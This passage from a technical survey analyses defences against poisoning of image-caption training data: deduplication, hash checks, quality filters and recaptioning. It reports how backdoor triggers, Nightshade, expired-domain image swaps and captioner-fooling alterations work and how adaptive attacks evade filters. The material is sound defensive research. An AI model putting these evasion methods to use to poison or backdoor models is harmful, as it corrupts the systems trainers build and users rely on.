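A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same hash. To remove exact duplicates, a curator computes the hash of every image, sorts the list and keeps one image per hash. This is fast and deletes only copies. But changing one pixel or saving the picture at a different quality produces a completely different hash.

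Exact matching can miss near-copies, as an example from malware detection shows. Some security researchers turn program files into images so that an image classifier can look for malware. In one collection of 10,281 such images, *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found that removing exact copies deleted 26.0% of the images and removing near-copies deleted 34.4%. The gap is probably wider for web photos, because websites routinely resize and recompress them.

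A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. A typical version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records the coarse pattern of light and dark as 64 bits. Resizing the picture flips only a few of these bits, so a curator can look for resized copies by counting the bits that differ between two hashes. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of pictures of data-centre hardware, allows up to 6 differing bits. Its algorithm goes through the pictures from largest to smallest. Each picture that has no group yet starts one, and every other ungrouped picture within 6 bits of it joins that group. To remove duplicates, a curator can then keep only the picture that started each group.

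If the hashes were random, two unrelated pictures would match under this rule about once in 220 billion comparisons, so in a billion-image dataset roughly one picture in 220 would match another by chance. The true number of false matches is likely to be higher, because simple pictures such as logos on white backgrounds have similar hashes.

Two photos of the same teapot from slightly different angles can have quite different perceptual hashes. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) find such pairs by comparing the images' CLIP embeddings, without using the captions. Comparing all 440 million images in their subset of LAION with one another would have taken about 190 quadrillion comparisons, so they sorted the embeddings into 50,000 clusters and compared images only within each cluster, which cut the number to a few trillion. Whenever a group of images in a cluster exceeded a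 chosen cosine similarity, they kept the one least similar to the cluster's centre and removed the others.

| Cosine similarity that counts as a duplicate | Share of the 440 million images removed |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 20% |
| 0.97 | 28% |
| 0.93 | 37% |
| 0.876 | 50% |
| 0.74 | 80% |

Removing 37% of the images did not reduce zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and removing half lowered it by less than 0.5 percentage points. The copies included about 307,000 European Union flags and 318,000 "Image not found" icons. Many others were product photos that several online shops had posted with slightly different captions.

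In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) searched the whole English part of LAION-5B for duplicate images in several days, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. They compressed the CLIP embeddings, looked up each image's approximate nearest neighbours and marked near-identical images as copies of whichever came first. They found about 700 million duplicates, a third of the images searched, with an estimated precision of 91%. This implies that around 60 million images were wrongly marked as copies.

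The dataset had this many copies because its curators had removed only repeated image addresses. For the DataComp pool, Gadre and colleagues removed repeated combinations of address and caption. That check keeps all 35 copies of a lighthouse photo with 35 different captions, even if they share one address. Some production pipelines have since added deduplication by content. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of SemDeDup that removed about 30% of a video training set.

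### Which attacks lose their copies

In the targeted attack by Carlini and Terzis, every poison pairs the same image with a different caption, so deduplicating by image leaves only one poison. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, success levelled off at 35 captions per image, so losing 34 of them should badly weaken the attack. Deduplication might not stop the attack every time, since Carlini and Terzis fooled 40% of their models with only three poisons.

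The copy that deduplication keeps may well be a poisoned one. Suppose the lighthouse photo appears once with an accurate caption and 35 times with captions about teapots. SemDeDup doesn't use the captions and chooses arbitrarily among identical images, so it keeps a poisoned copy about 35 times out of 36. To prevent this, a curator could delete the whole group when its captions disagree. The rule would have to compare the captions' meaning, because unpoisoned copies of a product photo also have differently worded captions.

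Deduplication removes a much smaller share of the poisons in a backdoor attack. These poisons are pictures of dogs, buses and beaches that have only the yellow star in common, so they are not near-copies of one another. But a small star barely changes a perceptual hash or an ordinary CLIP embedding, so each poison is a near-copy of the same picture without the star. Carlini and Terzis took their pictures from the training set, which still contained the clean originals, and deduplication would remove one picture from each pair. If the choice were random, about half of the poisons would survive. An attacker who used new photographs would lose none.

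Embeddings from a model that has already learned the backdoor would not help much either. In Carlini and Terzis's poisoned model, images with the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Judging by the results of Abbas and colleagues, a threshold low enough to treat them as duplicates would remove roughly 70% of the dataset.

Carlini and Terzis had already warned that the algorithms used to clean web data "are not intended to be a security mechanism". These algorithms remove obvious noise and were not designed to stop an opponent who knows how they work. Slight random noise in the pixels defeats exact matching without weakening the attack. A perceptual hash or an embedding tolerates this noise. Carlini and Terzis still expect attackers to get past any duplicate detector, because a determined attacker can search for small changes that fool it, and years of research have not solved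 that problem.

No published experiment seems to measure how deduplicating a training set changes the attack success rate. The closest result is for a database that a model searches while answering questions. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five malicious pairs per question to such a database and then removed images with repeated SHA-256 hashes:

| Database | Attack | Success before | Success after |
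|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek (481,782 pairs) | Mismatched | 98% | 54% |
| InfoSeek | Plausible | 94% | 94% |
| OVEN | Mismatched | 96% | 78% |
| OVEN | Plausible | 88% | 88% |

The five mismatched poisons for each question all used the same image, so the filter removed all but one. The plausible poisons had no exact copies, so the filter removed none of them. A single poison still fooled the model more than half the time, but this result probably overstates the danger for training. The search gives the model the poison as it answers, whereas in training the poison is one pair among millions.

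### Is it still the same picture?

Curators can also use hashes to protect a dataset against swapped images, including those an attacker serves from an expired domain. They compute the SHA-256 hash of each image when they collect it and publish the hash beside the address and caption. The trainer's software hashes each file it downloads and discards any whose hash differs from the published one.

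This stops every swap made after the curators computed the hashes, however well the new picture is disguised. It doesn't protect against poison that was already in place by then, because a poisoned picture that someone posted on their own page gets a valid hash too.

The check also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so strict checking would have kept a third of the dataset. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed in harmless ways, such as resizing or recompression.

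Even without a check, trainers lose some images because they can no longer download them. For *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues could still download 98.3 million of the 128 million images (77%) in a subset of the DataComp pool. Some of the downloaded images will also have changed.

A trainer can keep the images that pass the check, since they are exactly the ones the curators screened, and rerun the caption comparison and other filters on the rest instead of deleting them. This would recover many of the 1.8 million changed images, but it would also let in some poisons, because the filters can miss them.

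Several large datasets now come with some protection:

| Dataset | What its publishers provide |
|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes of the images, added after the warning from Carlini and colleagues |
| DataComp pool | SHA-256 hashes of the images from the start |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes |
| Public Domain 12M | The images themselves |
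| MMC4, OBELISC | No image hashes at release |

Before Re-LAION-5B, LAION published hashes computed from each pair's address and caption, which stay the same when somebody swaps the picture. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that, for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, LAION compared its data with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses and removed 2,236 links. That comparison can't show that one harmless picture has replaced another. In 2026, Oh, Park and colleagues released new captions for about 490 million images from existing datasets in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*. Their list of released materials includes hashes of the captions, which reveal changes to the text but not to the pictures.

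Publishing hashes helps only if trainers check them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. They have since added optional SHA-256 checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they logged.

*Public Domain 12M* avoids the problem by storing the images. If its maintainers have to replace one, they choose a similar picture from about 25 million other public-domain images.

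### Accepting small changes

Comparing perceptual hashes lets a trainer keep images that a website has only resized or recompressed. But Carlini and colleagues argue that it would not meaningfully stop a poisoner, who could alter the poisoned image until its hash matched the original's.

Evidence is mixed on how hard it is to push a picture's hash towards that of a chosen other picture. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested such attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, three widely deployed systems. They almost never worked, except for a 43% success rate against NeuralHash at a loose threshold, at which many unrelated pictures already counted as matches. However, these were black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the system's output. A dataset's hashing method has to be public so that trainers can run it,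 so an attacker can also study the code.

Attackers may not need to forge a match, because images with small changes can pass a perceptual hash check. For example, the new owner of an expired domain that hosted accurately captioned photographs of teapots can serve the same photographs with a yellow star in the corner or with Nightshade's faint distortions. These changes should hardly affect the perceptual hashes, so the images pass the check. Perceptual hashes are therefore most useful against crude swaps, such as replacing a teapot with a lighthouse.

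*Double Down on Defense* (2026) strengthens an existing hash without retraining it, by protecting the published reference and making the matching decision harder to evade. It deals with altered copies that should match but no longer do. That would help a curator find duplicates, but the check on downloaded images has to prevent false matches.

Checking images against their original embeddings can also reject a large share of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with its original CLIP embeddings and counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99. About 45% of the images fell below that threshold. A lower threshold would keep more images but would also let an attacker alter them more without being detected.

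### Trusting only what many sites agree on

Web data in general has no trusted original to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a trainer could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so a poisoner would need to control many sites. They compare this to how a blockchain relies on agreement among many computers, and leave the details to future work.

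Deduplication deletes the copies that the proposed rule counts, so a curator would have to record how many sites carried each pair before deduplicating.

The rule would also discard much legitimate data. At a cosine similarity of 0.97, only half of the images in the LAION subset had a duplicate. Requiring even two copies would remove the other half, including most personal photographs and probably many pictures of rare subjects. Flags, stock photos and "Image not found" icons would easily pass.

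Independent sites are hard to count because, as Lee and colleagues point out, curators extract the address of the image but not of the page that shows it. Many pages load their pictures from a shared hosting service, and 50 domains account for about 45% of the English pairs Lee's team studied. A thousand unrelated people who post on Pinterest would therefore look like one site. To count the pages properly, curators would have to go back to Common Crawl and save the page addresses.

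Even then, one attacker can own many sites. Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains sell for low prices, so buying 35 of them would not cost much. If all 35 sites showed the lighthouse photo with a caption about a teapot, their captions would agree, and the rule would delete the photographer's own page, the only one with the correct caption. A curator could give less weight to sites that changed hands recently or share an owner, but an attacker can register domains under different names and wait.

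## Quality filters and the share of poison they leave

Curators already filter most large image-caption datasets to make models more accurate. These quality filters discard most of a web crawl, including many poisons. The filtered dataset is much smaller, so the remaining poisons can be a larger share of it than they were of the crawl.

### Quality as a benchmark score

In the DataComp benchmark, Gadre and colleagues fixed the pool of pairs, the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and left only the choice of pairs open. To test a filter, one applies it to the pool, trains a CLIP model from scratch on the pairs it keeps, and measures the model on 38 tasks, which range from ImageNet to satellite images and tumour tissue. If *A(S)* is the model trained on a subset *S*, the quality of the subset is

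$$Q(S) = \frac{1}{38}\sum_{t=1}^{38} \text{score}_t\big(A(S)\big)$$

None of these tasks tests whether the model calls one particular lighthouse a teapot, or how it responds to a yellow star. The poisoned models that Carlini and Terzis trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so removing the poisons would have left *Q* almost unchanged. A curator could tune a filter to raise *Q* for years without learning whether it catches poison. Li and colleagues call quality and malicious influence "different targets". To measure safety in the same way, the curator would need the attack success rate of *A(S)*, which requires knowing the attacker's target.

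DataComp's pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and the number of training examples always equals the size of the pool. A smaller dataset is therefore repeated until the model has seen the full number. These are some of the results for the pool of 1.28 billion pairs:

| Filter | What it keeps | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 1.28 billion | 45.9% |
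| Basic rules | English captions that are not too short, images that are not too small or too elongated | 298 million | 51.6% |
| Text-based | English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class | 317 million | 56.1% |
| Image-based | Images that resemble ImageNet pictures | 293 million | 57.2% |
| CLIP score | The best-fitting 30% of pairs | 384 million | 57.8% |
| Image-based and CLIP score | Pairs that pass both filters | 140 million | 63.1% |

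For the image-based filter, the team grouped the images' CLIP embeddings into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training picture, and kept only those clusters. On the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, the two filters together kept 1.4 billion and raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%. OpenAI's CLIP had reached 75.5% with the same amount of computation. Smaller random subsets of the pool always did worse than larger ones, so the gain came from which pairs the filters kept.

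Two of these filters would do little against a poison that targets an ImageNet class. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "teapot" and uses a picture of a lighthouse as the poison. The caption will normally mention a teapot, so the text-based filter keeps the pair whatever the picture shows. The image-based filter ignores the caption and keeps any picture of a lighthouse, so only the CLIP score checks whether the picture and caption match.

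### Filters that learn what to keep

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, asked what kind of CLIP model makes the best filter. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide, since a model with 30% lower accuracy than OpenAI's could filter just as well. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. The team gradually replaced 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean web dataset, with raw pairs from Common Crawl, and even a small portion of raw data made the filter much less useful. They call the raw data "poisoned", but it was ordinary web noise.

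They started their best filter from OpenAI's CLIP, trained it on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, and then fine-tuned it on COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet. It therefore gives high scores to pairs whose text describes the image as a careful caption would. They kept the top 15% of the DataComp pool, and a model trained on those pairs, the same size as Gadre and colleagues', reached 81.4% on ImageNet. A larger model, trained on about 5 billion pairs from a pool of 42 billion, reached 84.4%.

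Verified captions should make it harder for an attacker to corrupt the filter. The public version is less reassuring because its training data included Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M, the two datasets linked to the accidental birthday-cake backdoor. It probably gives a high score to any picture with the trigger and the cake caption.

Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test* (FLYT), train a filter directly on the benchmark goal. A scoring model assigns a weight *w* to each pair in a batch, and a second CLIP model, with parameters θ, takes one training step on the weighted batch:

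$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pairs}}(\theta, w)$$

Here η is the step size. The method then measures the updated model's loss on a batch of ImageNet pictures and works backwards through the step to see how each weight affected that loss. Pairs that lowered the loss get higher scores next time.

On its own, this did about as well as DataComp's baselines. A version that learned to combine 12 scores did better, reaching 35.9% on ImageNet with the 128-million-pair pool. The final step drew pairs at random, favoring those with high scores, and lowered a pair's score each time it was drawn. That raised accuracy to 40.1%, compared with 36.7% for the filter by Fang and colleagues on the same pool. These figures are much lower than the ones above because the models trained on a hundredth as many examples.

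A real photo of a teapot with a yellow star in the corner and a true caption should help a model on ImageNet about as much as any other teapot photo, so this method would probably not give it a low score. The best-scoring pairs appeared once in the unfiltered pool and up to 56 times in the final training set. If the starred teapot were among them, the model could have seen it as many as 56 times instead of once.

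*Mixture-of-Scores* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines up to 18 scores from existing models and gives more weight to those that agree with one another. A small CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions reached 13.9% on ImageNet without filtering, 14.3% on average with a single score, and 15.6% with the mixture.

The scorers disagreed widely about which pairs to remove. When each removed its lowest-scoring pairs, the removed sets had almost no pairs in common, even when each scorer removed half of the data. This presumably means that almost no pairs were in every scorer's removed set, since if two scorers each removed half the data with no overlap, one would have removed exactly what the other kept.

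Current curation work has much the same aims. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, lists the approaches used in earlier work on vision-language models: removing duplicates, filtering for quality, choosing the mixture of sources, recaptioning and adding synthetic data. The list does not include removing poison. *DOSE* (2026) uses ready-made models to rate the quality of the text and its fit with the image, which avoids training a filter. Gadre and colleagues addressed poisoning by publishing image hashes, not through their quality filters.

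### When filtering raises the poison rate

Suppose that the pool of 12.8 billion pairs contains 128,000 poisons, a poison rate of 0.001%, and that a quality filter keeps 1.4 billion pairs, or 10.9% of the pool. The change in the poison rate depends on how often poisons pass compared with pairs in general:

$$\frac{\text{poison rate after}}{\text{poison rate before}} = \frac{\text{share of poisons kept}}{\text{share of all pairs kept}}$$

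The pass rates in this illustration are invented:

| | Plausible poisons | Mismatched poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Share that passes the filter | 80% | 5% |
| Poisons left | 102,400 | 6,400 |
| Poison rate after filtering | 0.0073% | 0.00046% |
| Change in the poison rate | about 7 times higher | about half |
| Training examples that are poisons | about 936,000 | about 59,000 |

The last row follows from DataComp's fixed amount of training. Without a filter, the model would see each pair once, so 128,000 of its training examples would be poisons. With the 1.4 billion pairs left after filtering, it sees each one about nine times. Although the filter removes a fifth of the plausible poisons, the model trains on poison seven times as often. Nine passes over one poison may be less effective than nine different poisons, since the attack by Carlini and Terzis relied on varied captions, but repetition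 is unlikely to weaken the attack.

The filter was less successful against the mismatched poisons than the lower rate suggests. It left 6,400 of them, and Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisons for a working backdoor. If the number of poisons matters more than their share, as most of the backdoor experiments suggest, the filter has helped but may not have stopped the attack.

The filter can also reduce the number of poisons needed for an attack like Nightshade, which has to outweigh the clean pictures of a subject. If Shan and colleagues' figures held for the DataComp pool, about 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million pairs, would mention dogs, and the attacker would need poisons equal to about 2% of those, or 256,000. If the filter kept 20% of the dog pairs and 80% of the poisons, only 2.56 million clean dog pairs would remain, and 51,200 surviving poisons would be enough. The attacker would then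 have to plant 64,000, a quarter as many as without the filter.

A curator can limit the repetition with little effect on performance. When Shechter and Carmon lowered a pair's score more sharply after each draw, the training set grew from 25.7 million to 29.4 million different pairs. ImageNet accuracy fell from 40.1% to 39.5%, but average performance over all 38 tasks rose slightly.

### Quality filters on poisoned data

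Li and colleagues ran a CLIP-score filter on 19 poisoned datasets as a comparison for their own method. On average, it caught 36.5% of the poisons and removed 4.6% of the clean pairs, but the results for individual attacks were mostly very good or very bad:

| Attack | Poisons caught | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, mismatched captions | 100% | 4.8% |
| Small patch as a trigger | 97.4% | 4.6% |
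| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| *Shadowcast* | 0% | 5.2% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 5.1% |

The filter caught nearly all of the *ToxicTextCLIP* poisons, despite their fluent captions. The few it missed were enough for the attack to succeed about 47% of the time, down from about 93% without a defence.

In the paper's main comparison, the filter caught 97.7% of BadCLIP poisons, but in a separate experiment, a CLIP-score cutoff that removed 5% of clean pairs caught only 2%. The two sets of poisons were presumably built differently, and the second set kept natural captions.

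These cuts were far milder than DataComp's, which removed 89% of the pool. A deeper cut would catch more poisons but also remove more clean pairs, so the poison rate would fall only if the cut removed a larger share of the poisons than of the clean pairs. For four of the five attacks in the separate experiment, poisons and clean pairs had almost the same typical CLIP score, so a deeper cut would probably remove both at similar rates and leave the poison rate about the same.

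That comparison may overstate how well the filter works, because the clean pairs came from curated datasets such as Conceptual Captions and COCO. In most pairs from a raw crawl, the caption matches the image much less closely, so a poison that looks like a typical COCO pair should pass far more often than the average web pair. The illustration's 80% is still a guess, but a pass rate well above the break-even point of 10.9% seems likely for poisons of this kind.

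Li and colleagues did not run the learned filters. They expect Data Filtering Networks and FLYT to have the same weakness, because each scores pairs individually while an attack works through the combined effect of many pairs.

*KAIROS* (2025) estimates the value of training data by comparing it with a clean reference set, and it did better than earlier methods on benchmarks for noise, wrong labels and poisoning. It is a general method, though, and a billion-pair crawl would need a reference set broad enough to include its rare subjects.

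### Aiming at a published filter

Researchers publish their filters so that others can check and reuse them. Shechter and Carmon, for example, released their scoring models, scores and filtered datasets, so anyone can work out how a pair would score before posting it. Jang and colleagues note that their hidden logos hardly change the CLIP score, so a poisoned pair made from a well-matched image and caption stays well above the threshold.

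An attacker who buys an expired domain doesn't have to pass the filter, because the pairs are already on the curators' list. When Carlini and colleagues used this route against Stable Diffusion's safety filter, they chose pairs that LAION had labeled unsafe. LAION publishes these labels to help trainers exclude such material, but the researchers also used them to find captions that suited the attack.

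Keeping the filter secret forces an attacker to guess the rule and probably waste some poisons, but a published dataset reveals a good deal about the filter that produced it. The DataComp pool and the part of it that Fang and colleagues kept are both public, so anybody can compare the kept pairs with the discarded ones. Shechter and Carmon built an imitation of that filter without its private training data. Models trained on the pairs it selected reached 34.2% on ImageNet, against 36.7% with the original filter. Secrecy should work better for a company that never releases its dataset, but even then an attacker can assume that clear photographs of common objects with accurate captions will pass.

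Curators can also use several different filters, so that a poison has to pass all of them. The disagreement Wu and colleagues measured between scorers suggests that this would catch some poisons that a single filter misses. However, the scorers disagreed mostly about pairs of middling quality and agreed much more about the best and worst ones, so a second scorer of the same general kind would add little against a poison that looks like one of the best pairs.

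Averaging the scores can also hide a single low one. If 17 scorers give a pair 0.30 and one gives it 0.05, the average is about 0.29 and the pair passes. *Mixture-of-Scores* gives the dissenting score even less weight than a plain average does. That makes sense when filtering for quality, where an outlier is usually a mistake, but the low score might come from the only encoder that responds to the alteration. This is another reason to inspect pairs with conflicting scores separately, although many of them would be unaltered pictures of rare subjects, because the scorers disagreed most about uncommon objects.

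## Replacing captions with machine-written ones

A quality filter throws away a good photograph if its caption is bad. Trainers can instead keep the photograph and have a vision-language model write a new caption, which is called recaptioning. Makers of image generators do this because web captions often describe the picture badly or not at all. Recaptioning also overwrites whatever an attacker wrote, so it can defend against poisoning. But the training data then depends on the captioning model, which an attacker can try to fool.

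### Rewriting 1.3 billion captions

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) created Recap-DataComp-1B by writing new captions for DataComp-1B, the roughly 1.3 billion pairs kept by Gadre and colleagues' best filter. Their captioner follows the design of LLaVA-1.5 but uses a stronger language model, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the caption.

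They kept the image encoder fixed throughout and first trained only the connecting network, on 558,000 pairs from LAION, Conceptual Captions and a third web dataset. They then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, and tuned the captioner further on an image-editing dataset.

The captioner received each image without its web caption, along with a prompt asking for the most detailed description possible. It generated up to 128 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, so identical files should get identical captions.

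The new captions were on average about five times as long as the old ones. For one picture, the web caption "Western Kingbird" became a description of a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch, which gives much more visible detail but omits the species. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated 10,000 pairs for fluency and fit on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.71 to 4.14. An ordinary CLIP model scored the old and new captions about equally, which Li and colleagues attribute to its training on short captions. A CLIP-score filter may therefore be unreliable for long machine-written captions.

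### Why trainers keep some web captions

To find the best mixture, the team trained CLIP models and small image generators on both sets of captions. Each time an image came up in training, the software used its web caption with probability *p* and its new caption otherwise. These are some of the results:

| Web captions (*p*) | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy | CLIP: right picture ranked first in a COCO search | Generator: GPT-4V score on detailed prompts |
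|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% | 1.40 |
| 80% | 69.2% | 42.2% | – |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% | 2.13 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 41.4% | 2.53 |
| 10% | 58.4% | 40.5% | 2.51 |
| 0% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 2.53 |

CLIP did badly when trained without web captions. The team attributes this to web captions keeping the model from adapting too closely to the captioner's style. The lack of names in machine-written captions probably matters too, since ImageNet has many classes for particular kinds of animals and a caption like the kingbird's doesn't teach them. The team settled on 80% web captions for CLIP, but a model with a larger text encoder made better use of the new captions and did best overall with about 60% web captions.

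The generator needed no web captions in its training data when its prompts were long and detailed. When the prompts were short COCO captions, its images were most realistic with 75% of the training captions taken from the web.

Recent image generators keep different amounts of web text. *MIRO* (2025) uses half web captions and half machine captions of about 200 tokens each. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English but gives no ratio. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training generators, uses the public model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to write several captions per image. The extra captions helped most when there were few images.

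*Nucleus-Image* (2026), whose training set has about 700 million images and 1.5 billion pairs, has a more elaborate rule. A CLIP-based model scores how well each web caption fits its image:

- Above 0.65, the trainers keep the web caption.
- Between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioner writes an improved caption from the image and the web caption together. The web caption also stays in the dataset as an alternative.
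- Below 0.30, a captioner writes a new caption without the old one.

These scores must be on a different scale from the CLIP scores discussed earlier, since most good pairs scored only 0.2 to 0.4 there.

### What happens to each kind of poison

Replacing every caption removes the mismatched ones. The lighthouse photo captioned "a blue teapot" gets a caption about a lighthouse. If the dataset has 35 copies of the photo with different captions about teapots, they all get the same accurate caption, which wastes some computing but does no other harm.

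Recaptioning also removes a trigger phrase from the caption, because the captioner never receives the web text. A phrase printed in the picture could still appear in the new caption, since captions in Recap-DataComp-1B mention the name on the side of a race car and the watermark on a photo of a cake.

With a mix, some of the attacker's text stays. If training passes over the data *E* times, the chance that it uses a given web caption at least once is

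$$1-(1-p)^E$$

The CLIP models in the table trained for about two passes. With 80% web captions, each false caption has a 96% chance of being used at least once. Even with 10%, the chance is 61% over nine passes, the number in DataComp's largest filtered run. Besides making the false caption less frequent, the mix pairs the same lighthouse photo with accurate captions, which counteract the false one. How much this weakens an attack seems to be an open question, because no published experiment has tested poisoned captions in such a mix at different values of *p*.

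The rule in *Nucleus-Image* should do better than random mixing against mismatched poisons, because a caption about a teapot will usually score low against a picture of a lighthouse, and the trainers discard low-scoring captions. The rule is weaker in its middle score band, where the captioner has to preserve names and other details from the web caption. It could copy a false name or a trigger phrase into a caption that otherwise describes the picture well.

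If the trigger is in the image, replacing the caption removes the poison only when the original caption doesn't match the picture. Suppose pictures of dogs and buses have the yellow star in the corner and captions about teapots. The new captions will mention dogs and buses, so the model has no reason to link the star with teapots. If the starred pictures show teapots, the new captions will mention teapots too, and the poison survives. A detailed caption might also mention the star, which could teach the model to treat it as a separate object, but this is a guess.

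Nightshade also remains effective after recaptioning. Shan and colleagues used BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, to write new captions for all the training images, and the attack's success fell by less than 6%. BLIP still recognizes an altered photo of a dog as a dog, so it writes the caption the attack depends on.

If an attacker swaps a picture after the captioner has processed it, the new caption will be false, so the trainer still has to check the image hashes or run the captioner on the files that will go into training.

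### Images that fool the captioner

A captioner can also turn a harmless pair into a poisoned one. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, from the University of Chicago group behind Nightshade, made changes to photographs that a person would hardly notice but that led a captioner to describe something else. A photo of a statue might get a caption about a cat. The attacker does not need to control any text, and the web caption may be accurate. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs draws statues when someone asks for a cat.

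They first checked 13 popular generators to see how common recaptioning is. Eight, starting with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, trained on captions from vision-language models, and six of those used a public model that an attacker could download and study. Of the other five, two were early versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and the makers of three had not disclosed how they got their captions.

The tests used three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and two image collections. An alteration counted as successful only if the caption named the attacker's subject and not the real one, and fitted a picture of the attacker's subject better than it fitted the original. Each colour value could change by at most 16 steps out of 255, twice the limit in *Shadowcast*. The alterations succeeded on 71–73% of images from LAION-Aesthetic and 89–93% of those from a collection of detailed photographs.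 Asking the captioner for a longer or more careful description made almost no difference.

Next, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, with poisons aimed at 25 subjects at once. They counted the attack as successful when the generated image did not show the requested subject, according to a CLIP model. This happened 9% of the time without poison.

| Poisons per subject | Attack success |
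|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

With 125 poisons per subject, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, two larger generators. The altered pictures worked about as well as unaltered pictures with deliberately false captions, or better, as on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (95% against 85%). Wu and colleagues suspect that the alterations raise the training loss, so each poison changes the model more.

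The poison was far more concentrated than in a web crawl. With 125 poisoned images for each of 25 subjects, a quarter of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In the team's only run from scratch, 500 poisoned images per subject made up about 2.5% of 500,000 pairs, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Every poisoned image in the table had already fooled the captioner. An attacker whose alterations work on 42% of images would have to plant about 300 per subject to get 125 that work.

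The altered images fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. The attacker could not inspect either model, and ordinary alterations almost never worked on a captioner they weren't made for, so the team used a version designed to work on many models. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 only on the images that had fooled the services, and the attack worked 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The abstract's claim of over 73% success against commercial models refers to these training results, not to the share of images that fooled the services. When the team reported the problem, Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

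*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) gives further evidence that captioners can be steered. Changing about 1% of each image made BLIP write the attacker's chosen caption for 94–96% of images. The attacker had full access to the model, and Parekh did not train a generator on the captions.

### Defences before and after captioning

Wu and colleagues tried cleaning the images before captioning them. The trainer makes a processed copy of each image, has the captioner describe the copy, and trains on the original with that caption. These are the results for the four pairs of subjects on which the attack had worked best, with CogVLM as the captioner. In the adapted attack, the attacker knew about the defences and designed the alterations to survive JPEG compression and a caption-agreement filter.

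| Processing | Images that fooled the captioner, basic attack | Images that fooled the captioner, adapted attack | Success on the generator, basic attack | Success on the generator, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression takes little compute and stops the basic attack completely, but it fails once the attacker prepares for it. Blurring was somewhat more robust, but not enough to protect the generator.

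They also tested filters on the finished pairs, each set to remove 5% of clean pairs. A filter for low-quality images caught 6% of the poisons, and one for badly written captions caught 1%, since the false captions were as fluent as any others. A filter for high training loss caught 45%. A filter for low CLIP scores caught all of them, because a caption about a cat doesn't fit a picture of a statue.

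The adapted attack cut the CLIP score's recall to 6%. The scorer, like the captioner, now misidentified the altered statue as a cat. The attacker in this test knew exactly which scorer the trainer used, but keeping the scorer secret may not help much. The CLIP score caught only 13% of the poisons made for the commercial services, even though the team had not tuned them to pass the filter. The team made those poisons with eight public CLIP-type encoders, and an alteration that fools all eight will probably fool a similar scorer.

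A more drastic defence uses a diffusion model to regenerate each image before captioning, which should remove the faint alterations. It cut the share of adapted poisons that fooled the captioner to 1.7%. But the regenerated images lost so much detail that their captions fitted the originals less well, lowering the average CLIP score from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the training set then fell below 0.2, a common cut-off for discarding pairs. The process is also far too slow for a billion images.

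### Relying on one captioner

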